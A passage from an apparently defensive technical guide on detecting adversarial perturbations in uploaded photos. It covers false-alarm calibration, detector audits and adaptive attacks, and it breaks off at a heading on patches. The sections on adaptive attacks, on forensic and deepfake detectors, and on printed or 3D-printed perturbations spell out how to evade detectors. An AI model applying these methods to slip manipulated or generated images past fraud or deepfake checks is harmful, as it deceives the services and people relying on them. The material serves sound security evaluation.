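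Another popular measure, F1, combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. It doesn't count harmless images that the detector correctly accepts, so it can favour detectors that flag many images. In *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, the Effort detector came second on F1 even though it flagged 59% of the real images.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million images, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless images, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

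$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%$$

so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is a real attack. Catching every attack would raise this only to 0.99%, so the operator has to lower the false-alarm rate instead. The table keeps the detection rate at 95%, which is generous, because a more lenient threshold also misses more attacks. The last column gives the number of calibration photographs that would put 100 above the threshold.

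| False-alarm rate | Alarms per million images | Share that are real attacks | Calibration photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.94% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% | 1,000,000 |

Security researchers know this as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson made the argument in 2000 about software that detects network intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that it is still unclear how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

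How low to set the false-alarm rate depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks do. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the cost of running the detector and the damage from the attacks it misses. In Yun and colleagues' figures for FGSM at 8 levels, the classifier alone handles 92.5% of clean images correctly. Adding the detector at a 1% false-alarm rate lowers this to 91.8%, because it rejects some images that the classifier would have got right, but raises the share of attacks that do no harm from 26% to 71%. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the system loses about 7,200 good images per million to stop 46 attacks, so the detector is worth having only if a successful attack does at least 160 times as much harm as a false alarm. Raising the false-alarm rate to 5% would stop another 20 attacks and lose another 32,000 good images, which makes sense only if an attack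 does about 1,600 times as much harm.

A bank that reads photographed cheques might well accept those odds. A site for holiday pictures probably wouldn't.

### Twelve detectors on 9,115 phone photographs

This assumes that the calibration photographs resemble the ones the detector will later receive. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argued that research on AI-generated images doesn't meet this assumption because its "real" photographs are mostly ten to fifteen years old. They took a few dozen pictures with two recent iPhones. One detector correctly classified every picture taken with an iPhone 13 mini in good light, but only half of those taken with it in poor light. The test was very small, and a much larger one followed in September 2026.

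von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, started from a public index of 5.5 billion web images and kept the large ones whose metadata named a smartphone maker. They then removed about 100,000 that looked like screenshots, logos, documents or illustrations, which left 935,399. From these they drew a sample balanced by manufacturer and ran twelve detectors of AI-generated images on 9,115 photographs (one slow detector, DIRE, on only 738). Every photograph in the sample is supposed to be real, so every rejection counts as a false alarm.

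They set each detector's threshold at its equal-error point, where the false-alarm rate equals the share of fakes the detector misses. They did this twice, once on older GAN-era images and once on NTIRE 2026, a recent benchmark of real and generated images. The two middle columns below show performance on NTIRE, and the last two show false alarms on the phone photographs.

| Detector | AUC, recent images | Detection at 5% false alarms | False alarms, old threshold | False alarms, recent threshold |
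|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID-DINOv3 | 0.624 | 6.5% | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 10.3% | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 8.4% | 97.9% | 58.2% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 6.8% | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.2% | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 13.5% | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| DIRE | 0.500 | 0.0% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 2.9% | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 8.1% | 3.6% | 91.3% |
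| Tiny-LaDeDa | 0.431 | 3.2% | 38.4% | 62.8% |
| NPR | 0.420 | 3.4% | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| AIDE | 0.417 | 2.8% | 44.6% | 83.1% |

Five detectors looked usable under the old thresholds, with false alarm rates of at most 11%. The same detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the same photographs under the recent thresholds.

The rise comes partly from how the threshold is set. A detector that can't tell real from generated images has an equal-error rate of about 50%, so a threshold at that point flags about half of the benchmark's real images, whatever they show. Most of these detectors were close to guessing on NTIRE. But Effort and IAPL flagged around 90% of the phone photographs, far more than this effect explains. RIGID and AEROBLADE gave fewer false alarms with the recent thresholds than with the old ones, so newer data don't always raise the rate.

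An operator who followed the five steps above would set the threshold directly on phone photographs, so the false-alarm rate would be 1% by design. But these detectors would still be useless, because at a 1% false-alarm rate on NTIRE, none of them caught more than 3.8% of generated images. The table also shows again that AUC can be misleading. IAPL has an AUC close to chance but the best detection rate at 5% false alarms, twice that of the detector with the highest AUC.

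Von Stryk and Keuper sorted the phone models into three groups, with no, light or heavy neural processing, and compared false-alarm rates between the first and last groups. Of the twelve detectors, four flagged the heavy group less often, by as much as 49 percentage points for Tiny-LaDeDa, and six showed no clear difference. Only two flagged it more often, which is the result Keuper and Keuper had expected. Von Stryk and Keuper suggest that newer phones remove fine noise that some of these detectors mistake for a sign of generation. Lighting made little difference for ten of the detectors, but AIDE's false-alarm rate was 25 percentage points higher in very low light.

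This doesn't rule out a problem with today's phones, because all the "heavy" pictures came from phones released between 2018 and 2020, and only 212 pictures in the whole collection came from a phone released in 2021 or later. The labels are also based on metadata, which anyone can copy or edit.

More importantly for a camera-consistency test, none of the twelve detectors is designed to detect adversarial perturbations, so the audit's percentages don't apply to detectors that are. The audit is still good evidence that a threshold set on one collection of images can't be reused on another.

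### Harmless processing that looks like an attack

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) provides some direct evidence for perturbation detectors. Kim, Kim and Woo cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the crops changed the outputs of eight deepfake detectors. A classifier trained on those changes detected PGD noise with an AUC of 0.98. They then ran the classifier on images from a competition and estimated each file's JPEG quality from the visibility of its block edges. The false-alarm rate was 6.7% at quality 90 or above, 10.5% between 80 and 90, 43% between 60 and 70, and 87% below 50. Across the 6,002 images in these groups, the rate was about 27%. Quiring and colleagues found an average quality of 83.5 online, which falls in the 10.5% group.

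Yun and colleagues set their detector's threshold for 5% false alarms on clean images, then processed the images in harmless ways. Changes in brightness and contrast barely changed the false alarm rate and blur raised it to 6.5%, but Gaussian noise raised it to 35% and pixelation to 79%. Recalibrating the threshold on images with the same processing brought every rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. Those figures cover only false alarms, though, and a threshold that lets pixelated images through presumably lets more attacks through.

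The calibration set therefore needs every harmless operation that is common among real uploads.

| Operation | Likely effect on camera traces |
|---|---|
| Resizing | Averages neighbouring pixels and damages the demosaicing pattern |
| Recompression | Rounds away fine noise and adds a grid of blocks |
| Filters | Smooth some regions, sharpen others and shift colours |
| Night mode | Merges frames, so noise no longer follows brightness |
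| Film grain | Adds noise that no sensor produced |
| Screenshot of a photograph | Resamples the picture to fit the screen and saves a new file |
| Cropping or straightening | Moves the repeating patterns or interpolates every pixel |
| Photograph of a screen or print | Adds a second camera's traces to what remains of the first |

Film grain is probably the hardest of these. In the earlier demosaicing example, adding independent grain of 4 levels to the daylight picture would cut the correlation between adjacent green values from 0.5 to about 0.05, while PGD noise cut it to about 0.03. Real grain effects are often clumpier, which may help, but a detector that relies on this correlation will probably flag many pictures with a vintage filter.

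Cropping can also cause false alarms. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a test that compares a picture with its original. The test made no errors when the harmless changes were mild compression and resizing, but in a further experiment on 25 images, it flagged every picture that had only been cropped.

Images also accumulate processing steps before they reach a service. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through platforms such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram, two to six times each, and separately re-photographed images from screens. A tester can repeat this procedure with the platforms that the service's users prefer. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) had already recommended testing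 adversarial defences on ordinary image corruptions.

Some of this variety belongs in the training data as well as the calibration data. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) trained a detector of generated images on photographs and on copies redrawn by an image generator's decoder. The copies were slightly soft, so the detector could learn to treat softness as a sign that an image was generated. When the training data included no blurred real photographs, it flagged 13–40% of degraded photographs as generated.

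A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for some kinds of upload. If a tenth of uploads come through one messaging app and the detector flags 9% of those but only 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is just under 1%. The operator should therefore compute the false-alarm rate separately for each phone model and upload route. Drawings and other images that are not photographs need separate treatment.

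### Noticing that the threshold has drifted

The threshold gradually becomes outdated as phones get new software and apps change their compression. The simplest warning sign is a change in the daily share of rejected images. Since attacks are rare, nearly all rejections are false alarms, so this share should stay close to the false-alarm rate the operator chose.

At a million images a day and a rejection rate of 1%, the operator should expect about 10,000 rejections, give or take 100 by chance. A rise to 1.1% adds 1,000 and is easy to see. A problem with one phone model is easier to miss. If a model accounts for 1% of uploads and a software update doubles its false alarms, the total rises by about 100, which chance variation can hide. That model's own count, though, rises from about 100 to 200, when chance would move it by only 10 or so. Separate counts for each phone model, app and route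 are therefore worth the small effort.

A jump in rejections might also come from a wave of attacks, so someone should look at a random sample of the rejected files before changing the threshold.

A detector can also miss perturbed images, which is harder to notice. Kim and colleagues built a second detector that separated perturbed images from the rest perfectly in a pilot with 100 images of each kind. When they refitted its statistics on the full collection, the typical score became almost seven times as large, and the detector then caught none of their 1,002 perturbed images. To catch such failures, the operator can keep a fixed set of perturbed photographs and test the detector on them after every change to the detector or the software around it.

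Recalibrating means repeating the five steps with new photographs. Photographs from the operator's own test phones, sent through the real upload routes, are safer than the latest uploads, which may contain attacks. Such attacks hardly matter at a target of 1%. At a target of 0.01%, if one upload in 10,000 is an attack, attacks alone could make up almost all of the 0.01% allowed above the threshold, and the new threshold would let them in.

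A new threshold also can't fix a detector whose scores no longer separate the two kinds of image. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) shows that moving the threshold of a five-year-old detector can help a good deal with little effort, but also that its scores for real and newly generated images overlap heavily. If the detection rate at the new threshold is too low, the detector needs retraining or replacing.

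### What to do with a rejected image

At the rates in the example, more than 99 of every 100 rejected images are harmless, so the operator shouldn't treat a rejection as proof of an attack or close someone's account over it. The operator can ask for the original file. If there isn't one, the operator can use the robust defence that Liu and colleagues suggest for flagged images.

A human reviewer usually can't see a perturbation but can easily see what the picture shows, so the reviewer checks whether the classifier's label is right. If it is, the service can accept the picture, because any noise in it has done no damage. If the label is wrong, the reviewer corrects it and keeps the file for investigation. At 30 seconds each, checking 10,094 alarms a day would take about 84 hours of work, so a service of this size would need a much lower false-alarm rate for people to check every alarm.

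The operator should record the phone model, upload route, score and outcome for every rejected image. The record should also include perturbed images that failed to fool the classifier, because they can reveal an attack early, as *Feature Squeezing* points out.

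## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates so far come from fixed attacks, which are computed without using the detector. These rates depend heavily on which attack is used. In 2017, a detector attached to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier caught 99% of images made with FGSM and one other simple method. When Carlini and Wagner tried their own attack, also made without using the detector, the best version of the detector they could train caught only 81% of the attack images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones.

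An attacker who knows about the detector can search for adversarial noise that it classifies as camera noise, so the evaluator has to run that search first.

### Adding the detector to the attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the noise plus a penalty *f* for not having reached the wrong label. If the detector gives an image the score *s* and rejects anything above the threshold τ, the evaluator adds a second penalty:

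$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\Big(f(x') + \max\big(s(x')-\tau,\;0\big)\Big)$$

where *x*′ is the perturbed image. The new term falls as the score falls and reaches zero once the detector accepts the image.

Schöttle and colleagues borrowed their high-pass filter from steganalysis. In the earlier patch of sky, noise of 8 levels with random signs raised the filter's residual from 0 to 12. If the attacker instead raises all nine pixels by 8, the centre and its predicted value rise equally, so the residual stays at 0. The extra penalty steers the search towards noise that shifts neighbouring pixels together and still changes the label.

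When the detector is a neural network, Carlini and Wagner merge it with the classifier by adding one more class, "adversarial", with the logit

$$\big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_i Z(x)_i$$

where *Z*<sub>D</sub> is the detector's own logit, positive when it rejects the image. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 4. If *Z*<sub>D</sub> is 0.5, the new class gets 6 and wins. If *Z*<sub>D</sub> is −0.5, it gets 2 and loses. The attacker can now run an ordinary attack on the combined model, because any image it labels "dog" has fooled both parts.

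The attacker's two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, sometimes conflict. Suppose that, for two pixels, a step of (5, 1) raises the wrong label's score fastest and a step of (−1, 1) lowers the detector's score fastest. Their sum, (4, 2), raises the detector's score, because its dot product with (−1, 1) is negative (−4 + 2 = −2). Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid this in 2021. Their selective attack works only on whichever aim it has not yet achieved. Their orthogonal attack removes the part of the step that affects the other aim. In this example it would move by (3, 3), which still raises the wrong label's score and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

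A detector that rounds or counts, as the SPAM features do, may have no useful gradient, so the evaluator has to estimate one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked a classifier deliberately designed so that its output jumps after tiny changes to the input. At each of 100 steps, they estimated a smoothed gradient from the results of 20,000 small changes. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. If a detector contains randomness, the attacker can average over many random draws in much the same way.

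### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested each of ten detectors at up to three levels of attacker knowledge. The zero-knowledge attacker is the oblivious one described earlier, the perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access, and the limited-knowledge attacker has to train a substitute on other images. Testing in this order saves work. If the zero-knowledge attack evades the detector, the other two are unnecessary, and if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge attack will fail too.

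The table gives the results for their L2 attack. The last column compares the average size of the noise with the size needed when there is no detector.

| What the detector uses | Attack that ignores it | Attack aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% detected (MNIST) | 10% more noise (MNIST) |
| A second network that examines the image | 98% detected (MNIST) | 13% more noise (MNIST) |
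| A second network on the inner layers | 81% detected, 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 34% more noise (CIFAR-10) |
| The rarest principal components | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by leaving those components alone |
| Only the main principal components, passed to the classifier | Not reported | Less noise than an ordinary convolutional network needs |
| Principal components of the inner layers | 62% detected, 37% false alarms (MNIST) | Unnecessary |
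| A statistical comparison of whole sets of images | No difference found | Unnecessary |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 86% more noise (MNIST) |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the classifier | 75% detected (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 80% more noise (MNIST), 5 times as much (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring before classification | 80% of faint attacks stop working | No more noise |

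The detectors that used a second network, or extra layers of the first, gave the least protection, and an attacker could fool them without having access to them. When the defense was an added "adversarial" class, an attacker who trained a substitute model on half the MNIST data fooled the real model 98% of the time. The noise had an average L2 length of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same attack on an unprotected model.

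Hendrycks and Gimpel's test of rare components depended on a peculiarity of the MNIST dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always 0. The rarest components consist mostly of those border pixels, which ordinary attacks change. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. A camera-based detector could also depend on a peculiarity of its test data, for example if all the clean photographs came from one phone.

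The detector that measured similarity to training images failed on CIFAR-10, scoring the adversarial image as more typical than the original photograph in 80% of cases.

The randomised classifier held up best. It runs the image through the network 30 times, switching off different parts at random, and flags the image if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by adding "adversarial" as an extra class. The detector still caught 60% of their images, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly good detector. They then looked for noise that gave the target label in many randomised copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time.

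Even so, the noise needed on CIFAR-10 rose fivefold, to an L2 length of 1.1. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is about 5 levels each, up from about 1. People still couldn't see it, but noise of 5 levels gives a test of camera traces much more signal than noise of 1. It might therefore be worth combining a randomised classifier with such a test, though the evaluation would have to include attacks on both together.

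Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers publish their code, test on more than MNIST and report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### "The Odds are Odd"

Designers followed some of this advice. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers then picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and bypassed all of them.

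One of the thirteen was "The Odds are Odd", a detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits move. The logits of a clean photograph should hardly change. An adversarial image has often only just crossed into the wrong class, so a little noise should move its logits a good deal. Tramèr later calculated that, if the published error rates were right, the detector would safely handle at least 66% of CIFAR-10 images against adversarial noise of up to 8 levels.

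Roth and colleagues had considered an attacker who knew about the random noise, and their tests averaged over it. The weakness was that neither attack they used was designed to make images as stable as ordinary photographs. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just inside the wrong class, so its images are less stable than clean ones. PGD pushes as far into the wrong class as it can, which makes its images more stable than clean ones, and the detector flags that too.

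Tramèr and colleagues therefore changed the goal. They took a clean photograph *x*\* from another class and searched for noise that would reproduce its logits:

$$\min_{x'} \;\|z(x') - z(x^*)\|_2^2$$

Suppose a cat picture has logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "ostrich", while a real photograph of a dog has 1, 6 and 0. The attack alters the cat picture until its logits are close to 1, 6 and 0, so it resembles a normal dog to a test based on logits. This attack cut the defended model's accuracy to 17% at 8 levels, and to 0% when it also averaged over the random noise.

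The same idea works on other detectors. A defence built from several generative networks combined four loss terms and rejected images with unusual scores. Its designers had attacked the whole defence at once and failed, even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms had much influence. They attacked that term and matched the scores of clean images from other classes, reducing the defence's accuracy to 1%.

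The equivalent attack on a camera-based detector would be to pick an accepted photograph and try to match its measurements, such as its residual strength and the correlation between its green values. Minimizing the detector's score instead could produce a suspiciously clean image.

### Testing the attack itself

When an adaptive attack fails, either the detector is good or the attack is bad. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues published a way of telling the two apart in 2022, called the binarisation test. It plants an adversarial image that the attack ought to find:

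1. Take a clean image and keep most of the defended network as it is.
2. Generate many versions very close to the image, and one or a few near the edge of the budget.
3. Replace the final layer with one that has two classes, and train it to separate the close versions from those at the edge.
4. Start the attack from the clean image, with the same budget as in the original evaluation.

Step 3 guarantees that some image within the budget gets a different label. An attack that can't find one fails the test and is too weak to support any claim about the original network. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. For eleven of them, the designers' own attack failed, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. When the defence is a detector, the planted image should also score below the rejection threshold, since otherwise the attack could pass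 without evading the detector.

A pass is only weak reassurance, because the real adversarial images may be harder to find than the planted one.

Some evaluations are clearly flawed from their reported results alone. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. That attacker could turn every image into the same plain grey, and any classifier would then have to give them all the same label. Tramèr also points to an MNIST detector that was claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

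### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr's theorem gives a more general check. It shows how to turn a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2, though the classifier may take far too long to run. The classifier's error rate at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

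The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If an attacker moves a photograph by ε and the detector accepts it, everything within ε/2 of the result has the same label. That includes the point halfway back to the original, which the classifier labels correctly, so the accepted label is correct too. But this detector can reject many harmless images. If the classifier is robust on 79% of images, the detector is only guaranteed to accept and correctly label 79% of clean ones.

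To use the theorem as a check, the tester needs three numbers that a good paper should report:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\ge\; 1-\text{false-alarm rate}-\text{miss rate}-\text{classifier's error on clean images}$$

Suppose a detector claims to catch 95% of *all* CIFAR-10 attacks within 8/255, with 1% false alarms, and protects a classifier that is wrong on 5% of clean images. Subtracting the false alarms, missed attacks and classifier errors leaves a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 1 − 5 − 5 = 89%. By the theorem, the designer could then build a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best one Tramèr found that was trained without extra data reached about 79%, and the detector's miss rate would have to be 15% for the claim to imply no more than that. Tramèr's figure is from 2021, so anyone running the check now should use a newer one.

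The accuracy to beat is lower for larger images. Tramèr lists a claimed accuracy of at least 76% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector on ImageNet, against perturbations of up to 10/255. That implies a classifier with 76% accuracy at 5/255, but the best classifier he had for comparison reached 30%.

A claim that passes the check can still be false. Two of the fourteen detectors passed. "The Odds are Odd" was one of them, because its 66% was below the record of 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to zero.

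Some evidence suggests that the factor of two holds in practice. Among methods with a mathematical guarantee, the best classifier Tramèr cites is certified on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and the best detector on 37% at 8/255. The theorem does not directly cover attacks that can't be measured as a distance, such as a printed patch stuck on part of the scene.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

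Adversarial training has made classifiers more robust, so it could do the same for detectors. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, propose RADAR, which trains the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. In every round of training, they use Bryniarski's attacks to compute noise that fools both the classifier and the current detector. They then train the detector to separate images containing this noise from clean ones.

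RADAR was tested on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, with an attack budget of 16 levels. Before RADAR, the detectors separated plain PGD images from clean ones perfectly. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, adaptive attacks succeeded 84% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% of the time on SVHN. After RADAR, the attacks succeeded 1% to 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost never on SVHN. The worst detector let through 6%.

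RADAR's results are very strong, so the check is worth running on them. For the weakest of the six CIFAR-10 detectors, the classifier is wrong on 7.6% of clean images, so the results imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 5 − 6 − 7.6, or about 81%, at 8 levels. For the strongest detector, the implied figure is about 89%. The record classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at 4 levels and 59% at 10.

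There are other reasons for caution. Lapid and colleagues tested the detectors with the attack used in training and a close relative of it. Their stated step size for PGD is 0.03, or nearly 8 levels. If the adaptive attacks took steps that large, each step covered almost half the budget, and the attacks could easily have stepped over small regions that fool both networks. Lapid and colleagues also report that the attacker's loss soon stopped falling, which they take as a sign of resistance. It could equally mean that the attack had run out of useful gradients.

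This doesn't prove that RADAR fails. A detector trained on adaptive attacks is very likely better than the same detector trained only on PGD, and adversarial training has held up under more scrutiny than any other practical defence. But how well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack was too weak. A binarisation test and an attack that matches clean images would be good next steps for RADAR.

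### Attacks on forensic detectors

Detectors of AI-generated images use many of the same fine traces as a camera-consistency test, and they have the same problem. Here the attacker starts with a generated picture and adds noise until the detector classifies it as a photograph.

Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid did an early study of such attacks in 2020. In its black-box test, noise computed on a substitute model cut a detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22, according to *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026). At 0.22, the detector usually rated a real photograph as more likely to be fake than an actual fake.

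Demchenko's team attacked three detectors that have no trained classifier. These detectors, including the AEROBLADE method from the phone-photograph audit, pass an image through the encoder and decoder of an image generator and measure how much it changes. Generated pictures tend to come back nearly the same, while photographs come back less accurately. With *E* for the encoder, *D* for the decoder and *d* for a measure of visible difference, the attacker looks for noise η that makes a fake come back badly:

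$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; d\big(x+\eta,\; D(E(x+\eta))\big)$$

The attacker needs only the generator's encoder and decoder, not a copy of the detector. For open generators, anyone can download both. In tests with 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs, a noise budget of 3 or 4 levels generally brought the AUC to 0.5 or below. Noise computed with one generator's encoder and decoder also worked when the detector used another's. Mild JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression did not.

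One detector recovered somewhat. Its full version also measures how well the generator's diffusion network can clean up the encoded picture, and this measurement became more useful as the noise increased. Demchenko and colleagues tested this on 100 pictures, and their attack didn't target the extra measurement, so an attack on the full detector might well undo the gain.

Kim and colleagues attacked trained detectors for a 2026 contest in making and detecting deepfakes. They generated 1,002 faces and used momentum PGD to add noise that lowered a weighted sum of twelve detectors' scores. The noise budget was 2 levels, about the strength of daylight camera noise. Each step simulated JPEG compression and randomly resized the picture so the noise would survive both. The attack got at least 96% of the faces past eleven of the twelve detectors.

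The exception was a detector that uses high-pass filters from steganalysis, like several detectors in earlier sections, but 83.4% of the faces still got past it. An earlier version of the attack blurred the noise, which stopped all gradients from reaching this detector, and none of the faces got past it. Testing only that version would have made the detector look unbeatable.

The methods in both studies apply directly to a test that looks for perturbations in real photographs, though neither study targets such a test. *ISPCloak (2026)* is more closely related to camera traces because it adds emulated sensor noise to generated images.

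### When the attacker has no copy

An operator can reasonably object that a real attacker won't have the detector's parameters. Kim's contest entry helps show how much that matters. In Kim's own trials, between 89% and 100% of the faces also got past five groups of detectors left out of the attack. In the official results, 90% got past the organisers' detectors but only 57.6% got past those of other teams.

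The attackers overestimated how well their noise would transfer. Cropping may be part of the reason, since Kim and colleagues couldn't fool detectors on both the whole picture and a crop of the face with noise within 2 levels. Some of the rival detectors may also have caught more fakes simply because they flagged more of everything, as the team's own entry did with real pictures. Still, secrecy seems to have stopped a good share of the attack, though more than half got through.

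Other evidence suggests that attacks often work on detectors they weren't built against. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) describes RAID, a collection of generated images whose makers attacked a group of detectors together. The resulting noise was about as effective against other detectors as a white-box attack. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a substitute for the inner-layer detector, 84% of their faint attacks also worked on the original, and 98% did when they added 28% more noise.

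An attacker may not need gradients. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) collects 156 image-processing tools based on public sources such as photography tutorials and software forums. None needs a graphics card on the user's machine, and nobody tuned them to a particular detector. Each of six current detectors of generated images was vulnerable to at least one of the tools. An outsider would still have to find out which tool works, usually by sending test images to the detector.

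Limiting how many trial images a user can submit is probably the easiest defence for an upload service. The gradient estimate that defeated the deliberately jumpy classifier needed two million trial images for every picture. An attacker could run that many on their own computer but would struggle to hide them from a service that counts uploads. Better attacks need fewer trials, and an attacker with a good substitute model may need none, so the operator should still judge the detector by its white-box results and treat secrecy only as extra protection.

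## Perturbations that carry real or forged camera traces

An attacker can imitate camera traces by searching for noise that a detector will accept, but it is often easier to let a camera add the traces. If the perturbation is already in front of the lens when the picture is taken, the file has the camera's genuine fingerprint and demosaicing pattern and, if the camera signs its pictures, a valid signature.

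The earlier sensor model, with perfect image *I*₀, fingerprint *K* and other noise Θ, shows why it matters where the perturbation enters. Here *h* is the camera pipeline and δ is the perturbation.

| Where the perturbation enters | Finished image |
|---|---|
| The scene | $h\big((I_0+\delta)(1+K)+\Theta\big)$ |
| The raw data | $h\big(I_0(1+K)+\Theta+\delta\big)$ |
| The finished file | $h\big(I_0(1+K)+\Theta\big)+\delta$ |

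Most attacks in the earlier sections add δ to the image file after the sensor and pipeline have produced it. When δ is in the scene, the sensor multiplies it by the same fingerprint as everything else and adds the usual noise. δ then leaves no inconsistency for a camera-consistency test to detect, however sensitive the test is.

### Printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld Nexus 5X phone, and ran the cropped pictures through Inception v3. They computed the perturbations without accounting for the printer or the camera. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the photographed prints, using 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack. The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that no longer worked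 after printing and photographing.

| Attack | Correct, clean prints | Correct, adversarial prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16 levels | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| FGSM, 8 levels | 70.6% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| I-FGSM, 16 levels | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| I-FGSM, 8 levels | 72.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Iterative, least likely label, 16 levels | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Iterative, least likely label, 8 levels | 76.5% | 69.6% | 86.3% |

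The crudest attack survived printing and photographing best. At 16 levels, the least-likely-label attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 1% on the digital files, but accuracy rose to 60% on the photographed prints. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on fine adjustments that printing and photographing destroy. In separate tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect.

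This helps defenders a little, since the attacks that are hardest to detect in a file seem to be the least likely to work as prints. But it only holds if the attacker doesn't account for printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro and six pictures. Ordinary FGSM and PGD noise of 2 to 16 levels did not survive printing at all, a worse result for the attacker than in 2016. When the attack instead computed its loss from the classifier's predictions for the printed and photographed picture, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

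### Objects that fool a classifier from many angles

A print held straight in front of a phone is an easy case for the attacker. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made attacks that also survive changes of angle, distance and light. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for an image *x*′ that works on average over a set *T* of random transformations *t*:

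$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *P* is the classifier's probability for the attacker's label *y*, *d* is the visible difference from the original *x*, and λ sets the balance between them. At each step, the software draws a few transformations at random and moves *x*′ along their average gradient. For a solid object, *x*′ is the colouring of its surface, and each *t* renders the object from a random viewpoint.

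Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle by Inception v3 and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each. The model classified 82% of the turtle photographs as a rifle, 16% as some other wrong class and 2% correctly. For the baseball, the corresponding figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The model always classified unperturbed prints of the same objects correctly.

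An attack that has to survive a wider range of conditions generally needs a stronger perturbation. This makes the perturbation easier for a person to notice, but no easier to detect with a camera-consistency test.

### Patches and projected light

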